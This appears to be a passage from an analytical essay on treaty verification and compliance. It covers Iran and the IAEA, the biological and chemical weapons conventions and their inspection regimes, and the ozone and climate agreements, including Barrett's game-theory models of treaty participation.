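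Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

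On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. A referral in 2006 led to sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time because China and Russia, which both voted against the referral, have vetoes and joined Iran in condemning the decision.

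Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming his country for the interruption reverses cause and effect. Najafi also said that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle and that inspectors have long been ready to return.

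Iran has security reasons to refuse inspections, however. A new war began in February 2026, and an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help someone bomb it. Iran has also cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These fears resemble Saddam's in the 1990s. But a government that had moved uranium to a secret plant would give the same reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran is protecting itself or hiding uranium. In a report described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted material.

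President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but the Western powers want inspections now. As in 1946, each side wants the other to take the first risk. Grossi has suggested a series of small technical steps, which might work if Iran expects to gain something from the later ones.

Other governments may conclude that inspections offer little protection, since North Korea left the treaty and kept its bombs while Iran stayed and came under attack. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, and North Korea could threaten Seoul even before it had a bomb. Still, a state deciding how much to show inspectors now has to consider who else might use the information.

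### The 2026 review conference

The dispute also dominated the NPT review conference, which members hold about every five years. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on a final document and did not put the draft forward.

Viet mentioned several disagreements but singled out a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

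It was the third such failure in a row. In 2015 the members disagreed about a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 about Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That would remove some causes of deadlock, but the consensus rule would still let a single government block the result.

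Viet called a third failure to agree on a final document "disastrous for this regime". But the members' obligations do not depend on such a document, and most delegations in New York restated their support for the treaty.

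## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons apply equally to all members, and almost every country has joined both. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no inspectors, only a support unit of about four people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members and its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with about 500 staff. Much the same governments negotiated both treaties, so comparing them gives some idea of how much inspectors matter, though the weapons also differ.

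### Why the biological ban had no verification

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) calls the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention "a true disarmament treaty" because it seeks to eliminate the weapons themselves. Members promise never to make, store or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts not justified by peaceful or protective work. Because this rule concerns purposes, it also covers microbes that nobody had engineered in 1972. But an anthrax culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner meant to do with it.

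Diplomats had usually discussed the two kinds of weapon together. Britain proposed a separate biological ban in July 1969, and in November President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the negotiations, the United States reasoned that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals had none. Biological weapons seemed an easier problem, so the United States wanted to ban them first.

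The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, but without the international investigations that Britain had proposed, and the Western governments conceded the point. The United States lost little by this, since it had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did and could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. France abstained in the UN vote on the treaty, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

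A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Only Russia has done so. In 2022 it asked for an investigation of American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

### A secret programme behind civilian laboratories

At about the same time, Moscow did nearly the opposite of what Nixon had done. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a large new programme built around the latest biotechnology. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* says that about half its staff developed weapons while the others worked on cures and antidotes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts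 nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, plus five military ones.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the plant, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to inspect it. Meselson, a Harvard biologist they consulted, thought the meat story plausible until he could visit in 1992. He and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

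The West learned the size of the programme from two senior scientists, who defected in 1989 and 1992. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw germ-aerosol test chambers that their hosts could not convincingly explain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits. But according to *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, Western experts could not get into the Defence Ministry's own facilities.

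In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker blames the treaty's failure to prevent such violations on its lack of an enforcement mechanism. The 1991 visits partly support this, since a few experts saw suspicious equipment within days. But the Soviet leaders of 1972 would not have let inspectors in. If the United States had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no treaty at all, as happened with chemical weapons for another twenty years.

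### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the members tried to add a way to check compliance with the treaty. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a complete draft. Each member would have declared its biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants every year. A new agency would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, and the hosts would have decided how much to show. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

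The United States announced on 25 July that it could not support the draft, even with changes. One reason was that inspectors would learn too little. Breweries, universities and drug companies use much of the equipment that a weapons programme needs, and a country that was cheating could sterilise a fermenter before a visit or work at an undeclared site.

The difficulty comes partly from false alarms. Suppose 5,000 sites could serve a weapons programme and five of them do. If inspectors correctly suspect four of the five but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the innocent sites, or about 250, fewer than 2 per cent of their suspicions will be right. In a chemical factory, traces of nerve agent have few innocent explanations, so the rate of false alarms might be 0.1 per cent. The inspectors would then wrongly suspect only about five sites, and 44 per cent of their suspicions would be right.

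American officials also argued that inspectors would learn too much. Biodefence laboratories study which germs a country cannot yet treat, and that information would be useful to an enemy. Drug companies feared losing trade secrets, since an inspector could take a swab containing a microbe that a firm had spent years improving. Their trade association opposed random visits and wanted inspections only in response to a specific suspicion.

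Supporters of the protocol replied that hosts would control access, as they already did under the chemical treaty, and that several governments had run trial visits without losing secrets. They wanted to stop governments from using large declared plants as cover, and to have investigators ready for another outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, though they did not expect to catch every small laboratory. A government that moved its weapons work to a secret site would have no innocent explanation if anyone found the site. Baruch had made the same argument about enrichment plants. European governments also complained that the United States had itself asked for many of the limits that weakened the draft.

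The supporters had the better case on large programmes like the Soviet one, while the Americans had the better case on small ones. The warning that a weak protocol would create false confidence is less persuasive, because the United States could have kept using its own intelligence. The concern about secrets was real. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet-style germ bomb, built a small production plant from commercial parts and planned to make a modified strain of anthrax. The government called this defensive research, which the treaty allows. Inspectors and other governments would have had trouble telling it apart from a weapons programme.

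In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members' review conference broke up without a result.

### Another attempt, from 2022 to 2026

The members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus and is supposed to report to a review conference in 2027.

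In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as a meaningful opportunity, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-time observer of the talks, found almost no substance behind the speech. The American government submitted no working paper. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, DiNanno, the under secretary who had criticised New START, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag risky research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. Software might well find suspicious patterns in publications or purchases, but someone would still have to visit the laboratories.

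The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and the annual meeting that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda. When the group met again in August 2026, some delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in private. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text.

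That figure overstates the progress, because none of the text is final until the members accept all of it. The draft would also do much less than the 2001 protocol. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to arrange technical help for poorer members, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that export controls remain deeply contested. The convention promises members access to biotechnology for peaceful purposes, and some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell.

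The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice.

### How the chemical treaty works

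The Chemical Weapons Convention also bases its ban on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one, and is otherwise legal. To make compliance easier to check, the negotiators sorted chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Group | Examples | Main thresholds | Notice of routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
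| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | No country may hold more than 1 tonne, for research, medicine or protection | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declaration above 1 tonne a year for most | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year | 5 days |
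| Other organic chemicals | Much of the remaining industry | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 5 days |

Members declare their weapons, old weapons factories and civilian plants above these thresholds. Inspectors visit the plants to check them against the declarations and to look for Schedule 1 chemicals. They can set their instruments to report only substances that matter to the treaty, which protects a company's other secrets. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and some 5,000 plants were liable to inspection. The average plant could expect a visit about once every twenty years, although inspectors go to the riskier ones more often.

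The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council of 41 governments can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see, and up to five days can pass between the notice and when inspectors enter the site.

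No government has demanded a challenge inspection. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and appear to clear the accused. The accused could also demand inspections in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much, and governments have less reason to fear it because it has never been used.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. American chemical companies had helped shape the inspection rules and lobbied for ratification, saying they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological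 protocol failed. But the trade limits did not persuade Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join, because they have security reasons to stay out and buy too little for the limits to hurt much.

### Destroying 72,304 tonnes

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria. Inspectors watched the destruction. Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and local residents objected to the plants. Russia finished in September 2017. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapon, a sarin rocket in Kentucky.

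The treaty deserves credit for only part of this destruction. Congress had ordered the US Army in 1985 to destroy most of its stockpile, which was ageing and leaking, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on large cuts in 1990. Russia was short of money, and Western governments helped pay for its destruction plants. The treaty added a requirement to destroy everything and outside confirmation that the declared weapons were gone, so each country could give up its last weapons without relying on the other's word.

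### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria disarm instead, and within weeks Syria had joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of these out of the country in June 2014, during the civil war. The threat of force and Russia's influence made Syria agree, but the two powers could act quickly because an agency with rules and trained inspectors already existed.

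Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Its forces also began dropping chlorine. The treaty forbids using chlorine as a weapon but leaves it off the schedules because water companies and factories everywhere use it. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found that impurities in the sarin matched the Syrian government's old stocks, and held the government responsible. It also blamed the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

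Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency name attackers itself, which was possible because no member has a veto. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for further attacks, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. But the members punished Syria only mildly, suspending its right to vote in the organisation in 2021. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and attacked other sites with Britain and France in 2018, both times without the Security Council's approval.

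After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors back. They now had more than a hundred suspected sites to examine, far more than Assad had declared. For eleven years, the inspectors had known that his declaration was incomplete but could not establish what was missing.

### Nerve agents in Salisbury and gas in Ukraine

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, one of a group called Novichoks that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. It did not say who was responsible. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died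 that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison.

The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, their first change to the lists. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill from a related agent that was still unlisted. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russian officials but did not demand a challenge inspection. An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, and a small laboratory could remove the evidence within five days.

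Russian troops have also used tear gas against Ukrainian trenches, according to Ukraine and its allies. The treaty lets police use such gas but forbids it in war. The OPCW found the tear gas CS in samples from the front line in 2024, though it has not formally named the user. Russia lost its seat on the agency's council in a 2023 election.

### Design, technology and military value

The politics of the 1970s explain why the original biological ban had no inspectors, but not why the 2001 attempt to add them failed. By then most of the same countries had accepted inspectors in their chemical plants. The new American government was more sceptical of treaties than its predecessor, which explains some of the difference. But the objections about fermenters, biodefence and stolen microbes came from the technology, and they had troubled American negotiators for years before the election.

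An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent to attack protected troops, so it also needs tonnes of precursors, large corrosion-resistant plants and somewhere to store the product. But germs multiply, and a bacterium that divides every half hour has more than 65,000 descendants after eight hours. Inspectors would therefore learn almost nothing by keeping accounts of material, as nuclear inspectors do. Vaynman and Volpe add that many lethal microbes have several peaceful and military uses, so even finding one is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

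The chemical treaty's inspectors did best with bulk stockpiles. They did worst with chlorine, which has civilian uses everywhere, and with Novichoks, which are dangerous in tiny amounts. The treaty's good design did not make up for these two properties, which biological weapons share.

The design of the treaties still explains part of the difference. Outsiders can identify a chemical attack, and often the attacker, within weeks, while it took thirteen years to settle what had happened in Sverdlovsk. The UN Secretary-General can now send experts to investigate the alleged use of either kind of weapon, but no international body has standing authority to inspect biological laboratories, so none can check US accusations that Russia and North Korea keep biological weapons programmes.

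Governments might do better to control the supply of DNA than to control laboratories. Many scientists now order DNA from specialised companies instead of extracting it from organisms. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, notes that in 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easy it was to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. She proposes that large economies open their markets only to suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This would work like the chemical treaty's trade limits. Checking suppliers would also be easier than checking thousands of laboratories, though this advantage shrinks as laboratories acquire benchtop machines that make DNA.

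Both bans were easier to obtain because generals doubted the weapons were useful. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. CBW Events largely credits the biological convention with keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. That is hard to establish, because weapons of doubtful use might have stayed rare anyway, and the Soviet Union, the one superpower that wanted a large arsenal, built it despite the treaty. If biotechnology makes germs more predictable, and so more useful to an army, more governments may be tempted to do the same.

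## Ozone and climate: two global public goods, two outcomes

Trade limits did not bring Egypt, Israel or North Korea into the chemical weapons treaty. Similar limits worked better in the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every country has joined the protocol, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals it was written to eliminate. Almost every country has also joined a climate treaty, yet global carbon dioxide emissions are far higher than when climate talks began.

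Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both depend on countries' combined effort, so each government would like the others to pay for cutting emissions.

### Why only four states join

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), the economist Scott Barrett models how many states will join such a treaty when nobody can force them to. The model assumes identical states that either cut their emissions or don't. Suppose there are 100 states, and each one that cuts loses 3.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 to get 1, so no state cuts alone. If all 100 cut, each would gain a net 96.5.

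States outside the treaty do nothing. Members decide together and cut only if doing so makes the group better off. With three members, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from cutting, so they would not cut. With four, each would get 0.5, so they would.

A treaty with four members is stable. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the departing state's net benefit falls from 0.5 to 0. An outsider gets 4 from the members' cuts without making any itself. If it joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out. A treaty with more than four members would shrink, because a state that left would save 3.5 and lose only 1 while the others kept cutting.

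With four members, the 100 states together gain 386, about 4 per cent of the 9,650 they could have had. In general, the number of members is the first whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. If the cost rose to 99.5, all 100 states would join, because the treaty would be worthless if any state stayed out, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that treaties of this kind attract every state only when there is little to gain.

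In his analysis, repeating the game does not sustain a large treaty. To punish one free-rider, 99 states would have to give up their own gains, so they would soon agree to overlook the offence. He also argues that compliance is easier to secure than participation. Members can punish a state for cheating as harshly as they would for leaving, so a treaty that can keep its members from leaving can also keep them from cheating.

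Real states differ in size and can cut by different amounts, so the number four is not a forecast.

### What trade restrictions change

Suppose the members also restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.05 for every member, leaving aside for now what the restrictions cost the members. Joining costs a state a net 2.5, which is the 3.5 it pays minus the 1 it gets back from its own effort. With four members, an outsider's trade losses are only 0.2. With 50 members they reach 2.5, and above that number a state does better by joining.

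| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider, free trade | Payoff to an outsider, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 51 | 47.5 | 51 | 48.45 |
| 99 | 95.5 | 99 | 94.05 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – | – |

An outsider deciding whether to join compares its payoff in one row with a member's payoff when there is one more member. At 50 members, both payoffs are 47.5.

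The treaty can now settle at four members or at 100. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) compares joining to a coordination game, though cutting emissions is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the terms used earlier, joining has become an assurance game, since each state wants to join if enough others do.

But no state wants to be the fifth or the twentieth member. A minimum participation clause removes the risk of joining early. If the treaty binds nobody until 50 states have joined, a state that ratifies early loses nothing if the others don't join, and the fiftieth state gets 46.5 instead of 0. The clause brings membership past the tipping point, and the trade restrictions then keep it there.

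Without trade restrictions, the clause would achieve much less. Suppose the treaty required all 100 states to ratify. If 99 ratified and one refused, the 99 could still gain 95.5 each by going ahead, so they would waive the requirement, and the state holding out would expect them to. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires, which suggests that these clauses usually help states coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

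### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It originally required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs by only half by the end of the century.

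The protocol took effect once 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Its members may not trade CFCs, or products that contain them, with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its market. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that other countries believed this threat because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restriction, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restriction. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but experts judged such a ban impractical.

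Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund has also paid their additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007, rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion. In Barrett's view, the fund left the free-rider problem in place but changed what rich countries had to agree on, from cutting their own emissions to paying for other countries' cuts.

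The ozone treaty's members still argue about money. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's own experts estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new dates bind all members without another round of ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment. The voting rule let governments begin with modest cuts while the science and the substitutes were uncertain. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

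The chemical industry came to support the treaty. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed limits until 1986. But the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make their replacements, which cost more and would have sold poorly while CFCs were legal.

The protocol now has 198 parties, and the Ozone Secretariat says they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Russia, the most serious early offender, announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, finds that the treaty's formal procedure for such cases could do little because members designed it after making most of their commitments, and those that feared strong enforcement accepted only a mild version. Russia changed course because donors offered to pay and other countries threatened trade sanctions. It closed its last CFC plants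 in 2000.

### Tracing illegal CFC-11

Members had agreed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, and none reported making any after that. The gas was once common in insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Leaks from old buildings and refrigerators could not easily explain this. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, and the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

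That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan. By modelling the winds, they traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the increase.

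Air crosses borders, so outsiders found this violation without inspecting any factories, much as satellites had counted missile silos. But detection took about six years, and measurements from the two stations explained only around half of the increase. The rest may have come from parts of China or other countries that the stations could not observe well. China's response is weak evidence about how a government would behave if it were the one cheating, since the producers were private firms and Beijing gained little from protecting them.

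The monitoring network has since weakened. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. Measured emissions still exceed what countries report, and the members responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

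The ozone layer is recovering slowly. NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 Antarctic hole as the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and attributed its size to unusual weather. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. The 2025 hole was small. According to a 2022 assessment summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

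### Kyoto: targets without a price for leaving

Negotiators hoped to repeat the success of Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It gave rich and formerly communist countries individual limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–12, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no limits. The treaty would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including enough countries with limits to account for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

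The Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions by 7 per cent. Months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The participation clause then gave the remaining large emitters more bargaining power, and the treaty that came into force was weaker as a result. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify. Russia had only to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and because its economy had shrunk, they were 29 per cent below that level in 2005.

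Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2005 its emissions were 25 per cent above the 1990 level. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But as Barrett pointed out in 2008, each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a looser one to cancel the penalty. Canada instead announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty, and it faced no trade restrictions for doing so.

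The countries that remained bound by their emission limits all met them, some by buying credits from others. Their compliance shows mainly that the limits were easy to meet. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

### Paris: pledges that countries choose themselves

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. It must report its progress but faces no penalty for missing its target. Almost every country joined, including China and India.

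The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention underlying the agreement. Most other members have stayed, but their latest pledges came late and fall short of the agreement's goals, and some countries had submitted none by the annual conference of November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Many governments were disappointed that the conference's decisions did not mention a move away from fossil fuels, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026).

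| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | All members, poorer ones later | Rich and formerly communist countries | Each country decides |
| How long limits last | Permanently, and members can tighten them | Five years at first | Until the next pledge |
| Cost of staying out | No trade with members in the banned chemicals | None | None |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund pays the extra cost | Credits for individual projects | Loans and grants, with no fixed share for each donor |

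The outlook for the climate has still improved. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Part of the improvement came from solar power, which became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Governments subsidised solar partly for domestic reasons, such as jobs and energy security, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed.

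### When everyone fears the same threshold

The members of the Paris Agreement aim to keep warming well below 2°C. If crossing some limit would be disastrous for everyone, fear of the disaster might make countries cooperate even without penalties. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2012.

The experimenters put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had a fund of €20 and 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. For every chip contributed to the group's pot, each member received €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could propose a target and pledge amounts before contributing, but the pledges were not binding.

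With a known threshold, the students are in an assurance game. If each contributes 15 chips, each spends €6 and gets back €7.50. If one student then held back a single €1 chip, every student would lose €15, so nobody gains by contributing less. But if the others contribute nothing, one student's chips are wasted. At least eight in ten of these groups reached the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could range from €10 to €20, made little difference.

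Groups behaved very differently when they did not know the threshold, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. Including the usual €0.05, a €1 chip returned €0.20 to its contributor and €2 to the group as a whole, so the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma. Most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

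By the same arithmetic, a player gains by contributing a €1 chip only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied this range and found a sharp divide between groups that faced little uncertainty, which often avoided the loss, and groups that faced more, which almost never did. Scientists are far from locating climate tipping points with so little uncertainty, so a modest improvement in climate science might change nothing.

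A third experiment, published in 2016, resembled the Paris Agreement more closely. Students reviewed each other's pledges and contributions. The reviews led them to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

The players were students with a few euros at stake, and unlike governments, they could not build solar panels or impose tariffs. The experiments are most useful for comparing conditions, since the first two groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold. The results suggest that governments can sincerely agree on a dangerous limit and still fail to stay below it.

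### Better design or an easier problem?

Protecting the ozone layer was cheap relative to its benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring Americans benefits worth over $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The estimated cost was less than 2% of the benefit, and in Barrett's model a state facing that ratio would act without a treaty. Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, but says the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

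Low costs help explain why rich countries wanted to act, but they are a weaker explanation for other countries. Developing countries had more urgent uses for their money, and they could have profited by making CFCs after the rich countries stopped. The fund and the trade restrictions dealt with both obstacles.

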